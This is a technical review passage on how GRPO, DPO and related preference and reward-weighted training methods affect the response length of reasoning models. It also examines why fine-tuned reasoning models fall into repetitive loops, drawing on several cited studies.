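A cleaner test of the length divisor would change only the divisor. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) comes close. It compares GRPO's averaging with the loss from DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. That total is 3,000 in the group of four above, so every token would have a weight of plus or minus 1/3,000. Both versions still divided by the standard deviation.

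When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO or DRPO, which both divide the loss by each response's length, wrong answers were much longer than right ones. They conclude that these losses do too little to suppress long wrong answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained stably under both methods, possibly because its response lengths varied less than the Qwen base model's. Early in training, the standard deviation of lengths within a problem was 45 percent of the mean for the DeepSeek model and 110 percent for the Qwen base model. The weights become more unequal as lengths vary more. GRPO's length bias may therefore matter more in base models than in models that have already learned to write long reasoning traces by imitation.

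The gap was the difference between the mean lengths of right and wrong responses, so problem difficulty could contribute to it. Nohara and colleagues also describe the two affected runs as unstable, and a model whose training is unstable may write long wrong answers for other reasons.

A failed replication in the same study supports the same conclusion. Group filtered policy optimization (GFPO) samples extra responses and trains only on some of them. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 per problem and kept the eight shortest, expecting shorter responses, as GFPO's developers had reported. Instead, both models they tested wrote longer responses than under DAPO's loss without the filter. They suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers, so training never penalized them. If so, this is an extreme version of GRPO's bias, with the penalty on the longest wrong answers reduced to zero.

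Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, test the theory indirectly and find less support for it. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using only the wrong responses in each group, or only the right ones. The bias should be strongest when training on wrong responses alone. They did not report response lengths for this comparison, but they reported how much accuracy fell when they limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which is a rough sign of how often a model needs more tokens than that.

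| Training | Accuracy lost on AIME 2024 | Accuracy lost on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 points | 10.4 points |
| Wrong responses only, GRPO | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Wrong responses only, length bias removed | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Right responses only, GRPO | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Right responses only, length bias removed | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Training on wrong responses left the model more dependent on long responses than training on right ones did. But removing the length bias barely changed this, so most of the difference must have another cause. Even the model trained only on wrong responses handled the limit better than the original model did. This is probably because training also cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, so unfinished responses counted as wrong and the model learned to finish sooner.

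### How much length does GRPO add?

In *R2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured right and wrong answers at two stages of GRPO training, using the first 100 GSM8K test problems. They also measured their own method, R2PO, which adds an output layer to produce more varied responses during training.

| | GRPO after 100 steps | GRPO late in training | R2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, right answers | 211.6 | 212.0 | 204.1 |
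| Mean tokens, wrong answers | 281.2 | 295.3 | 281.6 |
| Length gap | 69.6 | 83.3 | 77.5 |

Right answers stayed the same length under GRPO, while wrong ones grew by 14 tokens, about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the growth to the weaker penalty on long wrong answers. But about five-sixths of the final length gap between right and wrong answers was already present after 100 steps. They label that checkpoint "Base", but it is not the untrained model, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap existed before GRPO began.

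The increase is also too small to be strong evidence. The GRPO models in the study scored 81 and 89 percent on the full GSM8K test, so a model that answered 100 problems once each would get only about 10 to 20 wrong. A few long responses, or a change in which problems the model got wrong, could account for the 14 extra tokens.

Right answers did not get shorter in this table, although the theory predicts that they should. Credit for needless checking could have offset the effect, but so could many other things.

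### Strengthening the penalty on wrong answers

If weak penalties make wrong answers grow longer, stronger ones should help. Yari and Koto (2026) point out in *AMIR-GRPO* that penalties are especially weak on hard questions. When only one response in a group of eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, while each wrong response gets only −0.38. Spread over a wrong response of 1,600 tokens, that is about −0.00024 per token.

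Their method adds a second term to GRPO's loss. This term compares pairs of responses in the group and makes the better-scoring one more likely relative to the other. A poor response can appear in several pairs and receive a penalty in each. The new term increases the total penalty, but it still averages over each response's tokens, so the division by length remains.

The extra term's effect on length depended on the starting model. It sharply shortened the responses of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and Yari and Koto attribute this to the removal of long, low-scoring answers. They describe the term as counteracting GRPO's bias in different ways depending on how capable the model already is. A stronger penalty on wrong answers therefore does not reliably shorten a model's responses.

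### When the same bias shortens responses

Dividing by length can also make responses shorter overall. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this bias has little effect in GRPO because the effects of right and wrong responses roughly cancel out. They find a larger effect in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant designed to make training more stable.

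The difference comes from clipping. GRPO excludes a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction since the model wrote the response. GSPO applies this rule to whole responses, using the average change across their tokens, so it excludes many more tokens at a time. In these experiments, GSPO excluded a wrong response once its average token probability had fallen by about 0.2 percent, and a right one once it had risen by about 0.25 percent. It excluded more wrong responses than right ones, and the remaining updates came mainly from right responses, among which dividing by length favors the short ones.

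Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings. Responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. Responses then grew faster than under GSPO, whereas Dr. GRPO's similar correction had curbed their growth. These results are compatible because dividing by length favors both short right answers and long wrong ones. Its overall effect depends on which kind has more influence on the updates.

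Their claim that the bias matters little in GRPO is about average length, and it could be true even if the length gap between right and wrong answers widens. In the four-response example, switching the divisor changed the average length by only 39 tokens but changed the gap by 112. The comparison between GRPO and GSPO tracks the average, so it cannot rule out a growing gap.

The training data can matter as much as the loss. In another experiment, Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same model with GSPO on a broad set of questions about images, and its responses shrank. When they added harder mathematics problems with the same loss, responses grew. The number of updates per batch can also affect whether responses grow or shrink. Nohara and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote shorter responses over time, and scored worse, when they made many updates from each batch of samples. With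 one update per batch, its responses grew steadily.

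## How do preference pairs and reward weights change length?

Training on preference pairs makes a model write more when the preferred responses are the longer ones, and can cut its output by half when they are the shorter ones. When responses are weighted by reward, length depends on which ones get a positive weight and whether wrong ones get a negative weight. In one experiment, wrong answers grew much longer only when training also gave wrong responses a negative weight.

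### One term for every token

For a single pair, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The loss falls as the quantity inside σ, the margin, grows. The margin is the difference between two implicit rewards, one for each response. Since a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so is its implicit reward:

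β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) = β · Σₜ log( π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) )

Here π(yₜ) is the probability of token t given the question and all earlier tokens. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every term is zero and length doesn't affect the margin. As training changes the token probabilities, a longer response can move the margin more because it has more terms. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 200-token response gains 2 and an 800-token response gains 8, before multiplication by β. DPO also gives every token in a pair a weight of the same size, positive in the chosen response and negative in the rejected one, whereas GRPO's usual loss divides by length.

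A model learns to write longer or shorter responses when the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in the same direction across many pairs. Suppose the chosen responses average 500 tokens and the rejected ones 300. Each update then makes longer continuations more likely and an end token after a short response less likely. The model can lower its loss by learning what made the chosen responses better, or simply by learning to write longer responses.

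### Discounting the extra tokens

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much DPO lengthens chat models' responses and proposed a correction, LD-DPO. They trained six models on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,000 preference pairs about general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, ordinary DPO lengthened the responses of all six models by 8 to 41 percent. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, one of the six (Qwen2-7B-Instruct) gave shorter responses after DPO.

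LD-DPO finds the length of the shorter response in each pair and discounts every token of the longer response beyond that point. The log-probability of the longer response becomes

(sum over the tokens up to the shorter length) + α · (sum over the remaining tokens)

With α = 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and with α = 0 it ignores the longer response's extra tokens. If the chosen response has 500 tokens, the rejected one has 300 and α is 0.5, the 200 extra tokens get half weight, so the chosen response counts as though it had 400.

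On AlpacaEval 2, Llama3-8B-Instruct's responses averaged 326 tokens before training, 393 after DPO and 308 after LD-DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model rose from 38.3 percent to 40.2 percent with DPO and 44.0 percent with LD-DPO. After LD-DPO, all six models wrote slightly less on this benchmark than before preference training. Liu, Bai and colleagues seem to have chosen α for each model using results on the same benchmarks, which would inflate the method's scores. The best values of α for the three instruction-tuned models were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Discounting the extra tokens completely gave worse results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, so some of that text was useful.

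The theory behind LD-DPO is weaker than its results. Liu, Bai and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the two response probabilities, and find that the derivative for the chosen response is π(y⁻ | x) / π(y⁺ | x) times the size of the one for the rejected response. They conclude that DPO gives far more weight to a long chosen response than to a short one, because longer responses have much smaller probabilities. But training changes the model's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability. This cancels the factor, so the log-probabilities of the two responses get equal and opposite weights. A sounder reason for DPO's sensitivity to length is that each log-probability is a sum over tokens, and longer responses have more terms in that sum.

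Under the simplest version of that explanation, discounting the extra tokens only in long rejected responses should weaken the push against long text, yet it shortened the output of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 393 to 351 tokens. Discounting them only in long chosen responses had almost the same effect (352 tokens). Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that discounting the extra tokens in long rejected responses stops DPO from fitting these pairs just by making the rejected response less likely, without learning to prefer the short chosen one.

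None of these were reasoning models, and their responses ran to a few hundred tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K differed little between the methods. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 82.7 percent after DPO and 83.8 percent after LD-DPO.

### Pairs that favor long traces

*Thinking Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkPO, which applies ordinary DPO to preference pairs meant to make reasoning longer. For each question, the chosen response is a long trace from DeepSeek-R1, and the rejected response is a short solution from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which does not write long traces. The two responses reach the same answer in about 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs.

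The table gives results for two models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the researchers trained themselves with supervised fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, tokens | DeepSeek distilled 7B, accuracy | DeepSeek distilled 7B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8 → 83.4 | 5,603 → 7,568 | 87.4 → 91.2 | 2,577 → 3,021 |
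| AIME 2024 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 21,579 → 23,901 | 56.7 → 43.3 | 11,419 → 12,875 |
| GPQA | 35.4 → 36.9 | 5,845 → 7,933 | 47.0 → 49.5 | 4,895 → 5,604 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 → 93.0 | 1,310 → 1,599 | 87.2 → 87.6 | 619 → 668 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 → 46.9 | 11,251 → 14,200 | 58.6 → 58.6 | 7,196 → 7,383 |

Length rose in all ten cases, but accuracy did not follow it closely. Yang, Jin and colleagues report that ThinkPO improved the first model's accuracy by 8.6 percent. That figure averages the relative gains on the five benchmarks, and most of it comes from AIME, where two more correct answers out of 30 count as a gain of about a third. Without AIME, the average relative gain is about 2.4 percent. Mean accuracy over all five benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 57.4 percent. For the DeepSeek model, it fell from 67.4 to 66.0 percent, again because of AIME, where correct answers dropped from 17 to 13.

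Increasing the length difference within pairs did not improve accuracy. Yang, Jin and colleagues trained another distilled model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, on three sets of 1,000 pairs, in which the chosen response was longer than the rejected one by an average of 621, 1,525 or 4,758 tokens. The set with the smallest difference gave the best overall results, but nearly all of its lead came from AIME. Average scores on the other four benchmarks were within about 0.6 points of each other across the three sets.

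In these pairs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote every chosen response and a different kind of model wrote every rejected one, so the training may have taught a style of reasoning, full of "wait" and "hmm", that happens to take more tokens.

### Pairs that favor short traces

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, built pairs that isolate length much better, because both responses in a pair are correct and come from the same model. They sampled 16 responses to each mathematics question from the model they were about to train, and kept only the questions it got right all 16 times. For each question, they used the shortest response as the chosen one and the longest as the rejected one.

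They compared several ways of training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on this data:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 4,223 | 88.1 | 558 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.0 | 3,467 | 85.0 | 419 |
| DPO | 90.4 | 2,601 | 88.0 | 464 |
| LCPO | 92.0 | 1,813 | 89.8 | 483 |

Ordinary DPO cut response length on MATH-500 by 38 percent, so DPO does not inherently lengthen responses. It probably lengthens them in chat models because the preferred answer in each training pair was usually the longer one.

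The last row is the method that Hong and colleagues propose, length controlled preference optimization. It replaces DPO's implicit reward with a score based on p, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

log( p / (1 − p) )

Training increases this score for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The score is averaged over tokens, so a response does not gain influence merely by being longer. The method needs no frozen copy of the model and used only 50 training steps, against 350 for the other methods.

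LCPO shortened responses on six mathematics benchmarks by an average of 51 percent for the 7B model and 57 percent for the 1.5B model. Accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point on any benchmark. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's average response length fell from 13,411 to 6,502 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 51.5 to 51.0 percent. The 1.5B model lost more accuracy outside mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its responses halved in length and its accuracy fell from 34.7 to 31.8 percent, while the 7B model's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

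A model can learn to write shorter responses from wrong answers. Hong and colleagues trained a 7B model with LCPO only on questions it had failed in all 16 attempts, so every chosen response was incorrect. Response length on MATH-500 still fell by 26 percent, and accuracy stayed at 92.0 percent. The model seems to have learned the length difference in the pairs without learning the errors.

### When both probabilities fall

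In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, DPO on preference pairs that favored short responses lowered the MATH-500 score by 1.8 points. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss with the same 7B model and different pairs. Its pairs followed a recipe from the developers of Kimi k1.5, in which the chosen response is the shortest correct one and the rejected response is either a correct one at least 1.5 times as long or a longer incorrect one. Accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.4 percent on MATH-500 and from 54.8 to 51.3 percent on AIME 2024.

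The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 12, the margin grows and the loss improves, even though the model is now less likely to write the chosen response. When Pan and colleagues tracked 1,000 pairs during training, both probabilities fell in 75.4 percent of them and both rose in 21.2 percent. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, in only 3.4 percent.

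The two move together because the responses resemble each other. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected one. A small DPO update moves the model's parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

The product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the same parameter changes affect both responses, which happens when both contain nearly the same algebra. Suppose |g⁺|² is 4, |g⁻|² is 9 and g⁺·g⁻ is 5. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by −1 and that of the rejected response by −4. Both become less likely, but the margin between them grows by 3.

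Pairs whose chosen response is the shorter one may be especially prone to this. A shorter response has fewer tokens contributing to its gradient, so |g⁺|² will often be smaller than |g⁻|², and the chosen response's probability falls whenever g⁺·g⁻ exceeds |g⁺|². By the same reasoning, pairs that favor long traces would more often raise both responses' probabilities, which might do less harm to accuracy.

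Pan and colleagues counter the problem by adding a term, −λ · log π(y⁺ | x), that directly rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely. On the same pairs, accuracy recovered to 92.8 percent on MATH-500 and 55.8 percent on AIME 2024. Correct responses on MATH-500 also got shorter, from 2,777 tokens with DPO alone to 2,373. The added term amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, but that fine-tuning alone reached only 90.8 and 54.4 percent, so the recovery seems to come from combining it with DPO.

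Hong and colleagues, by contrast, blame this term for the accuracy that another method, ORPO, lost on their pairs, and they designed LCPO to counterbalance it. They did not test DPO with the term added, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Still, their LCPO results suggest that a model can keep its accuracy without the extra term if the score handles length differently.

Pan and colleagues' full method, ChainPrune, combines the extra term with better preference pairs. It splits 16 sampled responses into steps, merges steps that mean the same thing, and looks for a correct path that is short in both steps and tokens. To test how much the pairs affect length, they also trained on the fifth-shortest and tenth-shortest correct responses. Average length on MATH-500 was 2,170 tokens with the shortest, 2,376 with the fifth-shortest and 2,427 with the tenth-shortest. Lengths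 on AIME 2024 increased in the same order.

The paper reports accuracy on MATH-500 and average lengths for correct responses and for all responses. These figures are enough to estimate the average length of wrong answers, which the paper does not report.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens, correct | Tokens, wrong (estimated) | Length gap (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 3,709 | 15,700 | 12,000 |
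| DPO, shortest correct response chosen | 90.4 | 2,777 | 16,300 | 13,500 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses | 90.8 | 1,891 | 10,900 | 9,000 |
| ChainPrune | 93.0 | 2,170 | 8,900 | 6,800 |

DPO shortened correct responses by a quarter but left the length of wrong responses unchanged, so the gap between the two widened even though the average response got shorter. ChainPrune nearly halved both the length of wrong responses and the gap. The estimates pool different questions, and fewer than 10% of responses were wrong, so changes in which questions the model got wrong could explain part of the difference.

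### Penalizing length directly

Another way to control length is to keep the pairs and add a length penalty to the loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the Ling family of language models, describes an early attempt using length-regularized DPO. The penalty shortened responses, but ordinary DPO performed better, particularly on mathematics and programming. The report gives no figures for the size of either effect. Its hypothesis is that hard problems need long solutions, and a general penalty weakens what the model learns from them.

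LCPO's success shows that mathematical reasoning can be shorter without being worse. The distilled DeepSeek models averaged thousands of tokens per problem, many of them probably unnecessary, so they had more to cut than a model that already writes compact solutions. Hong and colleagues also took their short responses from questions the model always solved, so every chosen response showed that fewer tokens were enough for that question, which a length penalty does not guarantee.

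The Ling developers also saw the probability of good responses fall, so in a later stage of DPO they added the same likelihood term as Pan and colleagues, with a weight of 0.05.

### Reward models with opposite biases

Reward models label many preference pairs. For questions with definite answers, the Ling developers sampled several responses and used reward-model scores to choose the best and reject the worst. If a reward model scores long or short text higher, the pairs it labels will have the same length bias. Reward weights and reinforcement learning rewards can also have this bias.

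In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K. For each question, they had a language model produce a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and an expanded version of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. A reward model without a length bias would do this equally often for the concise and expanded versions.

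All five reward models had a significant length bias, but its direction varied. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, and much better when it was long, so it was apparently responding to length more than to correctness. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, more often giving a concise wrong answer the higher score. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. If the rewriting introduced mistakes, part of the penalty on long answers would be deserved.

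The apparent direction of a reward model's length bias can also depend on the test. The newer Skywork-Llama-8B tended to score longer responses higher across the varied responses in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Yet Fein and colleagues class it among the models that overcorrected for length. A reward model can give long responses higher scores in general, perhaps because they are often better, and still score a padded correct answer too low.

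To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations for expanded and concise answers and removed the component along which the two differed. For the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between length and score on RewardBench2 from 0.61 to 0.07. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to GSM8K questions. The correction nearly eliminated the link between length and score among answers to the same question, but raised average accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. They did not train language models on the corrected scores, so how the correction affects a trained model's response length is unknown.

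### Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones

Reward-weighted fine-tuning has no pairs, so the weights alone determine which lengths become more common. If no reward is negative, the model that best fits the training data produces each response in proportion to its reward. For example, if a question has two responses, one of 200 tokens with reward 2 and one of 800 tokens with reward 1, the model should learn to write the short one two-thirds of the time. Its responses would then average 400 tokens, compared with 500 if the rewards were equal.

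Negative weights only make some responses less likely, so they give the model no such target. Samineni and colleagues compared training only on correct responses with training that also lowered the probability of incorrect ones, with equal weight. In both cases, the model wrote the responses during training. They measured response lengths for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to make a specified number.

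When the model was trained only on correct responses, length hardly changed, and correct and incorrect responses stayed about equally long. When training also made incorrect responses less likely, correct responses grew slightly longer, while incorrect ones first got shorter and then much longer. GRPO produced the same pattern.

The extra length in this experiment therefore came mainly from the treatment of wrong answers, and little came from rewarding right ones. Mu and colleagues' separate training runs on right and wrong responses also suggest this. Samineni and colleagues attribute the extra length to the weaker per-token penalty that long wrong answers receive, but they did not test negative weights without dividing by length, so the negative weights themselves could be responsible. Accuracy also rose during training, so the remaining wrong answers may have come from harder problems.

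Penalizing responses can make a model write more or less, depending on how those responses differ from the ones that training favors. In Hong and colleagues' preference pairs, the rejected responses were the model's longest, and penalizing them helped halve the length of its output. The Countdown data labeled responses only as right or wrong and did not mark a long failure as worse than a short one.

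Leaving out the wrong answers avoids the growth in length but can cost accuracy:

| Training | Countdown, 0.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 44.0 | 53.6 | 75.0 |
| Incorrect responses only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| Both | 37.9 | 65.9 | 76.4 |
| GRPO | 37.7 | 71.4 | 78.2 |

For the 1.5B model on Countdown, where Samineni and colleagues measured length, training on correct responses alone led to a score 12 points lower than training on both correct and incorrect responses. The smaller model scored 6 points higher with correct responses alone, and on GSM8K the choice made little difference. Training on incorrect responses alone worked on GSM8K but failed completely on Countdown, where the untrained models almost never found a correct answer. Lowering the probability of incorrect answers gives such a model very little information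 about what a correct one looks like.

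## Why does a fine-tuned reasoning model repeat itself?

A reasoning model tends to repeat itself when restating a fact or starting again is easier to learn than the step that would advance the solution. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so loops are hard to escape. Reward-guided fine-tuning does not seem to be the usual cause. In two models tested before and after reinforcement learning, the share of looping or unfinished responses barely changed. However, rewarding length can train a model to pad its answers with repetition. Preference training against looping responses can make loops rarer.

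### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues report that with greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses to AIME problems, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B, the teacher model it had learned to imitate. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop just as rarely, so most of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops must come from something it failed to learn.

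To see how a learning failure could cause a loop, they trained small models on an artificial task. Each problem is a map with a start point, a junction and five paths leading from the junction, only one of which reaches the goal. The training examples are walks across the map that resemble a reasoning trace with backtracking. At every point, the walk takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

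Returning to the start is easy to learn because the model only has to copy the start point's name. Most forward steps are easy too, since every point except the junction has a single exit. But at the junction, the model must work out which of five similar exits leads to the goal, and ordinary next-token training usually fails to teach this.

Suppose the model cannot tell the five exits apart. It gives the restart probability q₀ and each exit the same probability q. Training then minimizes

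−0.3 · log q₀ − 0.7 · log q, where q₀ + 5q = 1

The minimum is at q₀ = 0.3 and q = 0.14. The restart is the most probable single step, even though the training walks moved forward more than twice as often as they restarted. Greedy decoding therefore restarts, walks back to the junction and restarts again. An idealized model whose next step depends only on its current position would do this forever. With n similar exits, each has probability 0.7/n, so the restart is the most probable step once there are three or more.

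The models that Pipis and colleagues trained could also use the history of the walk, and some of their walks eventually escaped. Even so, greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of problems, whereas choosing an exit at random would succeed in 20 percent. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the right exit easier to learn, the loops disappeared. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version had an error in how it handled filler tokens during training, which affected the artificial task but not the results for real reasoning models.)

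Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, breaks these loops but does not correct the probabilities that cause them. Pipis and colleagues showed this with a variant of the task in which the training walks sometimes tried a wrong exit. At temperature 1, the trained model took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal in 72 percent of problems, compared with almost all for a perfect learner. Similarly, OpenThinker3-1.5B rarely loops at high temperatures, but its responses remain much longer than its teacher's.

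Real reasoning models also loop more when the next step is hard. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the study's 20 hardest AIME problems, compared with 13 percent for the 20 easiest.

Pipis and colleagues also tested both models on the letter-pairing problem, where the student had endlessly repeated one fact about two-letter words. They cut that response off just before its final loop and had each model continue it. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. At temperature 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with one of the student's 50. They tested only one response, chosen to illustrate looping, and used another language model to judge the continuations. But the difference is large, and it fits the explanation that the student gave too little probability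 to the steps that would have helped.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while still working through a problem. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several more times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern by removing the hard choice from their artificial task. In the new training walks, each exit from the junction has the same probability. The walk follows one exit to the end and restarts if the goal is not there. A perfect learner would give each exit a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but it gave some exits slightly higher probabilities than others, and the most probable exit was the same at 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction.

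Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, even when its lead is small. On average, the model took its most-used exit about 12 times per problem, and it reached the goal in only 44 percent of problems.

The errors are partly built into the probabilities that the model learned, although the model might be copying its own earlier choice as well. The exit with the second-highest probability also stayed the same at 60 percent of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never selects that exit, so copying cannot explain why it stayed the same.

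Because these errors are small, a little randomness is enough to overcome them. Accuracy was about 99 percent at every temperature above zero that Pipis and colleagues tested, and at temperature 1 the walks were as long as a perfect learner's. Changing the training data also worked. When the training walks favored exits they had not yet tried, greedy decoding never took the same exit twice and solved every problem. Traces that try something new after a failure might therefore make better training examples for reasoning models, but Pipis and colleagues did not test this.

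The two causes can combine, so that a failed attempt becomes more attractive than an untried one. In another version of the task, the junction has ten exits. The training walks take the right exit with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. At first, the model cannot tell the exits apart. After a failed attempt, it can distinguish the exit it just tried from the other nine, but it still cannot tell those nine apart.

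At best, the model gives the failed exit its usual probability of 0.125 and divides the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, which get about 0.097 each. The failed exit is still the most likely choice, so greedy decoding takes it again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results, in which greedy decoding solved 15 percent of these problems and took its most-used exit about 17 times on average.

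### Why a loop is hard to leave

As OpenThinker3-1.5B repeats a passage, the probability of its most likely next token rises toward 1. The hard-step explanation does not predict this rise. In the artificial task with exploration, the probability of a restart stayed near 0.3 no matter how long the loop continued.

When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that only looped, the probability of a restart began to rise toward 1 as a loop went on. In the version without exploration, at temperature 0.2, the average number of restarts per problem grew from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20 to 10 percent. Real models could acquire the same tendency from pretraining data, which may contain a few texts that repeat the same passage many times.

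Repetition may sustain itself through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that in the two models it studied most closely, attention went mainly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens consist only of repeated text, they strongly influence what comes next, so the model becomes more likely to repeat them again.

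A model's reasoning can start to repeat before its wording does. Duan and colleagues built a detector that monitors a model's internal activations for a lasting shift toward the patterns typical of loops. Across eight models, it flagged 64 to 76 percent of looping responses before the repeated text began, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also wrongly flagged 24 to 34 percent of normal responses, perhaps because the reasoning in some of them repeated itself for a while and then recovered.

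Words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent just before a loop and receive more attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that these words help trigger the loop. However, a model that is already stuck would also write more of them, so the timing does not show which causes the other.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it tests an intervention during loops. A language model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. When LoopGuard detects a loop, it removes the repeated stretch from this cache. On prompts designed to cause loops, the method lowered the share of looping responses by more than 90 percentage points. However, it also discards much of the older text, so the test does not isolate the effect of removing the repetition.

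Repetition already in a response can also make a different model loop when it continues that response. Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue the response about eight-digit numbers from two points. When it started from the first contradiction, it found the mistake and eventually solved the problem in all five attempts. When it started from a later loop, after much more repetition, all its greedy continuations looped too.

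### Repeated digits and repeated sentences

Duan and colleagues built a benchmark called LoopBench to provoke loops. It contains 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require a model to keep track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

They distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a string of digits for more than 500 tokens. No problem asks for more than 500 digits, so a longer repetition cannot be part of a correct answer. In a statement loop, the model repeats one or more sentences. The table shows how often each kind occurred in some of the models, as a percentage of responses:

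| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0 | 36.0 |
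| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 24.3 | 5.8 |

Numerical loops are about as common in base models as in reasoning models, so training a model to reason probably does not cause most of them. Statement loops are rare in base models but much more common in reasoning models. They rose from 1.7 percent in Qwen3-8B-base to 10.4 percent in Qwen3-8B, while numerical loops became slightly rarer. The training between those two versions involved more than rewards, so this comparison cannot show which part caused the increase.

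Pipis and colleagues suggest that the rise may occur because reasoning traces are full of restatements, checks and fresh starts. Under the hard-step explanation, a model needs an easy alternative that leads backward in order to loop, and these steps can provide one. Ordinary chat responses contain fewer of them, and several of the chat models that Pipis and colleagues tested rarely looped.

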